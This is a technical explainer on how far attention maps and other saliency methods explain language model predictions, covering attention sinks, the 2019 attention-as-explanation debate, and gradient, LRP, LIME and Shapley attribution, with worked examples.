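The usual explanation is that softmax makes each row of weights add up to 1, so a head that responds only to a particular pattern still has to distribute a full unit of weight when the pattern is absent. If that weight goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the result. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that puts a high weight on the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the start marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the start marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest.

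Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax transformers can't solve some tasks without an attention sink. In his task, the model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero at every other position. If the model gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, their values would have to be almost zero, but it needs those values to compute the average at the trigger. The weight therefore has to go to a token whose content the model never needs, which in this task is the first. The proof shows that a one-layer model needs a sink at every position without a trigger, and that a deeper model needs one in at least one layer and position. A variant of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can solve the task without a sink.

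The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later token can attend to it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes small networks trained on data in which position carried no information. The sink still formed on the first token, and when the mask let all the other tokens attend to the first few, the sink spread across those few.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep a deep model from blending its tokens until they are hard to tell apart. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a text for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further into other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker. Their argument would explain why sinks become more common as models grow, and it fits their finding that small models trained on passages of only 128 tokens had almost no sinks.

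### What happens when the sink is dropped

Many people delete the first column and rescale the remaining weights so they add up to 1. This makes the map readable, but it can make an idle head look active. In the following example, both heads have the same map after rescaling.

| | First token | "loan" | "income" | "late" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
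| Either head, rescaled | removed | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Half of head A's weight was on the words, compared with only 2% of head B's. A simple precaution is to delete the sink's column from every head, average the heads, and rescale only the average, so that head B counts for very little. The label should also state how much weight was deleted. Weighting by vector length often makes deletion unnecessary, because the sink's short value vector reduces its contribution. In the deeper layers, one can probably leave out the heads with the strongest sinks, since *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing them one at a time has little effect on a model's score on a general knowledge test.

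Deleting the column from the map is very different from deleting the token from the text. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a marker always in first position, then ran them without it. The sinks disappeared, but the models' prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so a map made this way would come from a model that was predicting much worse than normal.

There is some dispute about whether sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, mentions recent work arguing that the sink holds global information that affects the output. If the sink is a fixed start marker in a model that reads from left to right, this information can't be about the particular text, because the marker attends only to itself and has the same vectors every time. But sinks also form on punctuation and on plain regions of an image. These come later in the input and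 can absorb content from what precedes them, so deleting these sinks is riskier.

### Models designed without sinks

Some recent designs reduce sinks by giving heads another way to contribute nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the token it is updating. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. The gated models also performed slightly better on most tests.

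Maps from such a model look cleaner, but they leave out the gate's effect. A gated head can give 0.9 of its weight to one word while its gate is nearly closed, so almost none of that word's content gets through. In an ordinary model, the reader can at least tell from the dark first column that a head is idle. For a gated model, one also has to multiply the contributions by the gate.

Attempts to remove sinks don't always work. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learned sink like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which is an extra destination for unneeded attention weight, not tied to any word. It absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink, and the developers left the learned sink out of their final design. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam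 and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the effect of gating in models with about a million parameters, though these are thousands of times smaller than the ones Qiu and colleagues trained. Measuring the first token's share of attention in the model at hand is easy, and better than inferring it from the model's design.

### Getting the weights

Some models no longer have attention weights in every layer. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of the 93 layers in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 use linear attention. These layers update a fixed-size summary with each token and never compute a softmax weight for each earlier token. A map can therefore cover only the other 24 layers, and rollout would have to skip most of the model. Xue and colleagues recorded weights from only five layers, all with full attention, in each of four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

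Researchers can derive something like attention weights from layers that don't compute them, but the results depend on the method. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) does this for Mamba, which uses a running summary instead of attention, and finds a sink on the first token that grows stronger with depth. Ran-Milo, however, cites earlier work reporting that Mamba-based models have no sinks.

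Even when a layer computes attention weights, the software usually discards them. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each head's grid has 100 million entries, and storing the grids of all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes per entry would take about 200 gigabytes. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention therefore compute the grid in pieces and never store it whole. Explaining a single output token requires only one row per head, or about 20 megabytes in total. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recomputed the weights they needed from the model's saved internal vectors.

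Most commercial interfaces don't allow this, because they return only text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Xue and colleagues used three of their seven models through such an interface, which gave them scores for the 20 most likely tokens at each step but no attention weights, so they had to leave those models out of the attention analysis. Running the same prompt through an open model would produce a map of that model's attention, not that of the model that gave the answer.

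## Testing whether the attention weights account for a prediction

A direct way to test an attention map is to change the weights, keep the text the same, and see whether the output changes. If a model gives the same answer with very different weights, the original weights are unlikely to have determined it. Much of the argument over attention maps since 2019 has been about tests like this, beginning with Jain and Wallace's experiments.

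The tests used networks much simpler than a current language model. A recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, which can carry information from the whole text. One attention step then gives every word a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted average of the vectors into a prediction. Such a network has a single attention map, so nobody has to choose a layer or a head to examine. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and hospital records, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

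### Comparing the weights with other measures

Jain and Wallace first tested whether attention ranks the words of a text in the same order as gradient and leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 is perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table shows averages for four of the datasets.

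| Texts | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) classified as negative | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts classified as baseball, not hockey | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital records classified as diabetic | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

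A τ of 0.40 means that attention and gradients rank about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the baseball posts, the figure is 54%. Attention and gradients agreed much more closely with the averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so its vector for "waste" contains information only about that word. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the low agreement, because it mixes information from different words before attention is applied.

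Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including pairs that are irrelevant to the prediction and whose order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On all but one dataset, those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Still, Jain and Wallace could not rule out that attention ranks the top few words correctly but not the rest.

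*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) attributes a more basic objection to Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement among a range of saliency methods. They argue that agreement is a proper test only if one of the measures is close to ideal. Otherwise, a low τ shows that two measures differ but not which one is wrong. The objection is fair, but leave-one-out scores at least have a plain meaning. Someone who reads such a network's attention map as a list of the words whose removal would change the output will often be mistaken.

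### Replacing the weights

For the next test, Jain and Wallace took a trained network, shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. The classifier had scored the film review containing "what a waste of time" at 0.01, and the median change from shuffling was 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had a very large weight.

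"Attention is not Explanation" also reports a search for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For one film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the score was still 0.01. A reader of the original map would conclude that the model reacted to "waste", but the new map would lead to the absurd conclusion that it reacted to "was".

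In one question-answering example, the passage is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is "Where is Sandra?". The network put most weight on the second "garden", as if it had used the sentence about Sandra. The search moved the weight to the first "garden", in the sentence about John, and the output changed by only 0.003. Judged by the new map, the network would seem to have reached the correct answer by chance.

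The design of the final layer helps to explain these results. For a classifier with two classes, the output is

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big)$$

where α is the weight of word t, s is the score that the final layer would give to that word's vector alone, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Any weights that produce the same weighted average of the scores produce the same output. Here is an invented example with three words, in which the weights move from "waste" to "was".

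| | Score of "waste" | Score of "was" | Score of "time" | Output with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Output with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder that blends words | −4.7 | −4.5 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Encoder that keeps them apart | −5.6 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

If the encoder has spread the bad news across the whole sentence, the attention step can retrieve it from any word. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes later work by Tutek and Šnajder that supports this account. In the recurrent networks they studied, all input words had roughly the same influence on the prediction.

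The positive diabetes cases were an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in a hospital record are near-certain signs of the disease. When the network predicted no diabetes, almost any weights gave about the same output. This makes sense, because that prediction depends on the absence of such words, which an attention map can't highlight.

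### An explanation or the explanation

In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace treated attention weights as free parameters. The network computes these weights with components trained together with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace cut this connection by substituting their own weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained network could produce the weights on "was". An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving a single output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that the search's success is unsurprising given so much freedom.

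They also reject the premise that a good explanation must be the only one. Suppose a review says that the film was a waste of time and that the writer walked out. Either remark would justify a negative verdict, and a map that highlights one isn't wrong just because another map could have highlighted the other. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection. They would want the model to highlight both remarks, but they allow that others may be content with one sufficient reason.

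The argument works when both words are good reasons for the prediction, but not for "waste" and "was", because "was" is no reason to dislike a film. The vector at "was" can replace the one at "waste" only because the encoder has already copied the relevant information to "was", so neither attention map shows which word the information came from.

Whether the objection about free parameters succeeds depends on what someone uses the map to claim. Substitute weights are irrelevant if the claim is only that the network took most of its average from the position of "waste", because the network did not compute them. But people usually mean something like the claim that the network reached its verdict because it attended to "waste". The substitutes matter a great deal to that claim, since the verdict would have been the same without that attention.

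Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the correlation experiments, which they found "convincing". Their own experiments concern replacing the weights, and the two offer these tests as checks that anyone can run before relying on an attention map.

### Does the model need its attention?

The simplest check is to train a second copy of the network in which every word always gets the same weight. If this copy performs as well as the original, the task doesn't require attention, and the map is unlikely to explain much. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the two using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. On the diabetes dataset, the model scored 0.775 with learned weights and 0.706 with equal weights. The scores were 0.964 and 0.960 on AG News, where the task is to tell business stories from world news, and 0.942 and 0.934 on the baseball and hockey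 posts. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the last two datasets from their later experiments.

So the most striking correlation in the first table, 0.08, comes from a task where attention contributes almost nothing. That makes it weaker evidence, but the correlations for diabetes and film reviews are also low, and Wiegreffe and Pinter kept those datasets.

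A network trained with equal weights can learn to compensate, so its success does not prove that the original network does not use its attention weights. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy on full-length film reviews fell by 0.8 points when a network was trained with equal weights, but by 6.3 points when equal weights were imposed on a network that had been trained with attention. The network trained with attention did rely on its weights to some extent, even though the task could be done without them.

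Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points and compared the maps. The maps were surprisingly stable for the short film review sentences. They differed widely between runs for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights Jain and Wallace found for those patients were less remarkable. This weakens the criticism of attention, but the variation is still a problem for users, because a hospital that retrained its classifier could get the same prediction for the same patient with a different map.

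### Training a model to attend elsewhere

To answer their own objection about free parameters, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network whose goal was to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. It minimized

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the new network's predictions (a) and the original's (b), and the second is the distance between their attention weights. λ sets how strongly training rewards weights that differ from the original's. The researchers reported the results using another distance between weights, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words.

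On film reviews, a network whose attention weights were at a distance of 0.615 from the original's had an F1 score of 0.905, no worse than the original's 0.902. On diabetes, the new network matched the original's score at a distance of 0.409, but its score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 when the distance reached 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that the search in finished networks had exaggerated how easily the weights can change. But they confirm that a working network can be trained to have misleading attention maps, which don't reflect the information it uses, and say this should make anyone looking for the one true explanation cautious.

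They then asked whether the alternative weights were as good as the originals in another sense. They built a diagnostic network that processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbours, and forced it to use weights from elsewhere. If the weights mark informative words, this simple network should classify well. These were its F1 scores:

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights from the original network | Weights from the trained adversary |
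|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia (acute or chronic) | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights were far better guides than the adversary's on every dataset except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception to the anaemia data, which are mostly positive cases with a handful of telling words, so the adversary stayed closer to the original. They conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which words matter.

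The diagnostic uses a different network to measure which words are informative for the task. The film review adversary in the last row scored 0.905 itself, but its weights gave the diagnostic network only 0.700, so it classified reviews well with a map that highlighted the wrong words. The original map highlights more informative words, which makes it more plausible and perhaps more useful, but this is only indirect evidence that the original network depended on those words.

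### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a test that is easier for attention to pass. They tested only whether the weights show how much each vector entering the last attention step matters, ignoring whatever the encoder had done before that. They set the highest weight to zero, scaled up the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Their main network summarizes each sentence and then attends over the sentences, usually ten or fewer, to choose among five or ten classes.

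In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the decision but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the highest weight does carry information. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision.

This is less damaging than it looks, because a text can contain the same evidence several times. Serrano and Smith note that a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, and the classifier needs just one of them. They therefore also removed weights one at a time, from the highest down, until the decision changed. If the ranking is good, the decision should change after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on gradients, which measure how fast the score of the chosen class changes with each weight.

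Removing words in the order given by the gradient ranking usually changed the decision after fewer removals than following the attention ranking. In every network with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In 10 of these 16 networks, the gradient ranking needed fewer for more than half of all texts. When a network attended over hundreds of words instead of a few sentences, changing the decision often required removing a large share of the words, including many with tiny weights, so removing only the dark words on such a map often left the decision unchanged.

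The comparison somewhat favours the gradient ranking, because it uses the class that the network chose. Attention weights are the same for every class, so a high weight may belong to a sentence that supports a different class. Serrano and Smith accept that one could define importance more broadly, as influence towards any class, but their narrower definition is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know why the model chose this class.

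They also varied how far the encoder could spread information. With a recurrent encoder, which covers the whole text, decisions changed late. The changes came much sooner with an encoder that mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This matches the difference that Jain and Wallace found between recurrent and averaging encoders. Probably the most useful finding of the exchange is that the more a network mixes words before the attention step, the less the weights show about individual words.

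### Measuring information instead of influence

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a more favourable conclusion about attention. They measured the mutual information between the vectors entering the attention step and the network's output, rather than changing the weights and observing the effect. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

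They sorted the vectors in each text by attention weight, then pooled the vectors of each rank across all texts. They grouped similar vectors into 50 to 200 clusters and calculated, for each rank, how much information a vector's cluster gives about the output. If the attention weights account for the prediction, the top-ranked vectors should give the most information. They measured how well the ranking by attention matches the ranking by information, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts mistakes near the top more heavily.

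For the recurrent encoder with the type of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used, the average was 0.92, close to perfect. Across all encoders, that type of attention averaged 0.80, while scaled dot-product attention, the type in transformers, averaged only 0.45. The networks had a single attention step and, for classification, no query from another token, so they were very different from a real transformer. The ranking also became unreliable when the weights were close together, so a map with one dark word deserves more trust than a map that shades all the words about equally.

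A τ of 0.92 is compatible with the low correlations that Jain and Wallace reported. Wen and colleagues tested whether attention finds informative vectors, and they acknowledge that they did not trace those vectors back to words. Their figures also describe a whole dataset, so they can't show that the attention map for a particular text is right. They repeated the measurement on networks trained to attend elsewhere, following Wiegreffe and Pinter, and τ fell by at most 0.09. They took this as a sign that attention is robust, but it could equally mean that a recurrent encoder puts much the same information in many vectors, so that a network trained to attend to other words still attends to informative vectors.

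### Tasks with a second text

Most of these experiments used tasks with one text to classify. Vashishth and colleagues argue that this choice produced much of the negative result. With a single text, the weight of a word depends only on its own vector and on fixed parameters, apart from the scaling that makes the weights add up to 1. Attention then works like a gate that lets some words through more than others. When the network has to compare a text with a question or a second sentence, the weights depend on both, and changing them does far more damage:

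| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights in training and use | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb), accuracy | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI), accuracy | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Questions that need one supporting fact (bAbI), accuracy | 96.1 | 51.7 | 28.3 |
| English to German translation (Multi30k), BLEU score | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

Part of this large gap comes from the design of the network. In the sentence-pair network, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects only the weights. With equal weights, the second sentence has no effect on the prediction, and the accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among the three labels would give. This shows that the weights carry essential information, but not that the highest weights fall on the words a person should regard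 as the reason for the prediction.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews they mostly were, but the network often gave high weights to both positive and negative words. In "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", the top words were "great", "too" and "bad". When the researchers shuffled the weights for other reviews, the top words usually became meaningless while the prediction usually stayed correct. In question answering, shuffling usually made the top words meaningless and the prediction wrong. The ratings only measure plausibility, so the useful evidence is how often the prediction stayed correct after shuffling.

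### What the exchange settled

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that attention in recurrent classifiers correlates weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that networks can reach the same predictions with different attention weights. Neither claims that an attention map is the only faithful explanation of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly deny that these findings support a general conclusion about attention as explanation. In *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language account of their paper, they warn against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to test their own model and task.

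The remaining disagreement is partly about assumptions that neither side can prove. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace assume that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so a faithful method should explain them in similar ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. But models can reach the same prediction by different methods. If the trained adversary processes reviews differently from the original model, both models' attention maps could be faithful, and neither would count against the other.

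The tests within a single network do not depend on these assumptions. If shuffling a trained network's attention weights does not change its output, the output did not depend on those particular weights. For the networks and texts tested, such a result refutes the common interpretation of an attention map, that the model gave its answer because it attended to the words shaded dark.

### What carries over to transformers

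*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with a single attention step. Serrano and Smith warn that attention with several heads, or between tokens of the same text, could behave differently. In 2022, Bibal and colleagues could still name only a few studies of attention as explanation that covered multiple heads.

Recurrent models can tolerate shuffled attention weights on some tasks, but transformers appear to tolerate them less well. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, adding one layer at a time, and performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including the classification of single texts. A transformer has no recurrent encoder to combine information from different words, so it depends on attention to do this.

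But shuffling is a crude test of a transformer, because it also destroys routine patterns, such as a head that always attends to the previous token. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) used a gentler test, replacing the weights that a pretrained transformer computes for each text with constant weights averaged over many texts. Replacing all the weights reduced performance by only 8% on average across six tasks, and replacing half of the attention matrices reduced it little or not at all. The better models lost more, so current models may depend more on text-specific weights. Still, if constant weights work about as well in part of a model, an attention map from that part does little to explain why a particular text led to a particular output.

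Given the same finding, a simple precaution is to average a head's weights over many unrelated texts of similar length and compare the average with the map in question. If the two look alike, the map mostly shows the head's usual attention pattern.

Jain and Wallace exploited the freedom to change attention weights with little effect on the prediction, and transformers retain some of that freedom. Bibal and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Brunner and colleagues, who divided a transformer's attention weights into a part that affects the output and a part that does not. In the original transformer, a head updating a token in a 1,000-token text uses 1,000 weights to produce 64 numbers. Preserving these numbers and keeping the sum of the weights at 1 imposes at most 65 conditions, so at least 935 independent small changes to the weights leave the head's output exactly as it was. Many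 attention maps can therefore give the same result in a long text, whatever the task.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports a recent experiment on models that generate text. The researchers added a constant to the pre-softmax scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head, which raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smallest LLaMA-3.2 model did not improve, a larger LLaMA model may have become worse, and in OPT-1.3B losses at longer distances cancelled out small gains at short ones.

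By contrast, inserting an extra comma between clauses often reduced the damage to predictions. The paper's explanation is that a new token gives the model another vector to compute with, whereas extra attention only changes how much the model uses the vectors it already has. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, two of the results rest on two runs each, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Pushing all heads equally could also miss an effect that a few heads would show.

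The mixing of words before attention is the problem that most clearly carries over to transformers, where it is worse. The recurrent classifiers had one encoder before one attention step, while a language model with 32 layers has mixed its tokens 31 times before the last map. The figures for recurrent networks, such as 0.40 or 0.08, give a reason to repeat the comparison on the model that produced the map, with leave-one-out scores for the same output, but they can't be used as estimates for that model.

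## Computing other saliency scores and checking them

Repeating that comparison on a current language model requires choosing other saliency methods, and the common ones can score the same text very differently. Each explains a single number, written f below, and the choice of that number also affects the result.

A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. When the model is almost certain of a word, the word's probability barely changes as its logit changes. If one of two candidates leads by 8 logits, its probability is 0.9997, and it rises by only about 0.0003 per further logit. Logits don't flatten out like this, but a saliency score based on one word's logit misses any text that affected the output by lowering a rival's logit, as Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*.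 Using the difference between two logits, such as those of "reject" and "approve", avoids both problems and also addresses the question "Why not something else?"

### Gradients

A token's gradient is a vector, with one entry for each number in the token's own vector x. There are two common ways to turn it into a score for token i:

$$g_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},\qquad \text{score}_i=\|g_i\|\quad\text{or}\quad \text{score}_i=g_i\cdot x_i$$

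The length of the gradient measures how sensitive f is to small changes in the token's vector, and it is never negative. The other score, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient and the vector entry by entry and adds up the products. It is a linear estimate of how much f would fall if the vector shrank to zero, and it is negative for tokens that count against the output.

After an ordinary run of the model, software computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass, which works from the output back to the input. Gradients therefore take little compute, but calculating them requires access to the model's weights.

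### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the actual input. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the actual input in m steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{score}_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)$$

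With enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), so anyone who runs the method can check whether m was large enough. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images, where a black image is an obvious choice. People have used vectors of zeros, the padding token that fills up short texts, and the mask token that stands for a hidden word in BERT's training. The points between the baseline and the text don't correspond to any words, so the method averages over inputs that the model never receives in use.

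### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the value of f and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each unit j passes its relevance R back in proportion to what each earlier unit i contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here a is the activity of a unit and w is the weight of a connection. In practice, a small number added to the denominator prevents division by almost zero. The method needs the weights and a modified backward pass, and takes about as much computation as a gradient. For some simple networks it is the same as gradient × input, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

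Attention complicates the rule because a head multiplies two things that both depend on the text, the weights and the values. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. In the three-token example from the first section, it would divide the head's relevance according to the tokens' shares of the result, so most would go to B. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also sends relevance back through the weights to the queries and keys. This requires knowing how the head's output responds to each token's score before softmax:

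$$\delta_j=\alpha_j\,(v_j-\bar v)$$

Here α is the attention weight, v is the value, and v̄ is the weighted average the head outputs, which is 0.89 in the example. The result is −0.53 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.01 for C. Slightly increasing the attention to A, the darkest token on the map, would therefore lower the head's output.

Jantsch and colleagues built a related method that separates the content a model moves between tokens from the routing (attention weights and gates) that selects it. An attention map shows only routing. In a test on film reviews, the method scored 38 (higher is better) when it weighted content and routing equally, 27 with content alone and 7 with routing alone.

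### LIME and Shapley values

LIME treats the model as a black box. It hides random subsets of the tokens, records f each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{w}\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

For each altered text z, z_i is 1 if token i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The factor π gives more weight to texts close to the original, and w_i is the token's score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used much the same procedure to find coefficients for attention heads.

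Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a text, one adds the tokens one at a time in every possible order and averages how much f rises when token i arrives:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all n tokens, and S is the set of tokens added before token i. A text of 20 tokens has about a million subsets and one of 100 tokens has more than 10³⁰, so SHAP, the usual software, uses a sample of the subsets.

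| Method | Access needed | Cost for a text of n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Output scores | n runs |
| Gradient, gradient × input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Relevance propagation | Weights, modified backward pass | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | One forward and one backward pass per step, with 16 to 1,000 steps in the studies below |
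| LIME | Output scores | Often 100 to 3,000 runs |
| Shapley values | Output scores | 2ⁿ runs for exact values, fewer with sampling |

LIME and SHAP can work through a commercial interface that returns the probabilities of likely words, as long as the word being explained stays on the list. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* notes that the computation SHAP needs for long texts limits its use at scale. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) switched from SHAP to LIME for this reason, and covered tens of thousands of examples, compared with roughly 100 in earlier work.

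### Why the methods disagree

Suppose a review contains the words "awful" and "dreadful", and either is enough for a negative verdict. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the verdict be f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). Both words are present, so the sum is 2 and f is 1.

The gradient is 0 for both words, because f stays at 1 when the sum moves slightly away from 2. The leave-one-out scores are also 0, since either word alone keeps f at 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives each word 0.5. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), f rises until both inputs reach 0.5 and is flat after that, so the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. The Shapley values are also 0.5, because whichever word is added first raises f by 1 and the other adds nothing, and each score is the average over the two orders.

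Now suppose the verdict requires both words, so that f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Gradients and leave-one-out scores describe how the output changes if one word changes. Integrated gradients and Shapley values take the difference in output between this text and a blank one and divide it among the words. A reader can't learn from a score of 0.5 whether deleting "awful" would change the verdict, because the score is the same either way. But two scores of zero would mislead a reader looking for the words that the verdict is based on.

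LIME falls between the two groups. If it weights all altered texts equally, it gives 0.5 in both columns. The more weight it puts on texts close to the original, the closer its scores get to the leave-one-out scores. The relevance propagation scores in the first column depend on how the network computes f. With a single unit capped at 1, each word would get 0.5. If the network computed the same function as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), all the relevance would go to the constant 1 and none to the words.

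The disagreement is easy to find in real models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four saliency maps of one film review for the same BERT classifier. Gradient length gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, integrated gradients gives it a middling one, and gradient × input and LIME both give it the lowest. Depending on the method, a developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to the names of film stars could find evidence for or against that suspicion.

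Several methods can agree on which words matter and still be wrong about the effect of changing those words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores that SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input gave to a language model's internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. These features are patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept. Methods that agreed more with one another did not reliably agree more with the measured effects. In the table above, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly but can still mislead someone about the effect of deletion.

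### Replacing the model's weights with random numbers

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on anything the model has learned. To check for this, Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. A map that reflects what the network learned should change.

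Plain gradients passed, as did gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which Raytheon BBN used in the DARPA programme. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass backwards through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that doesn't use the network.

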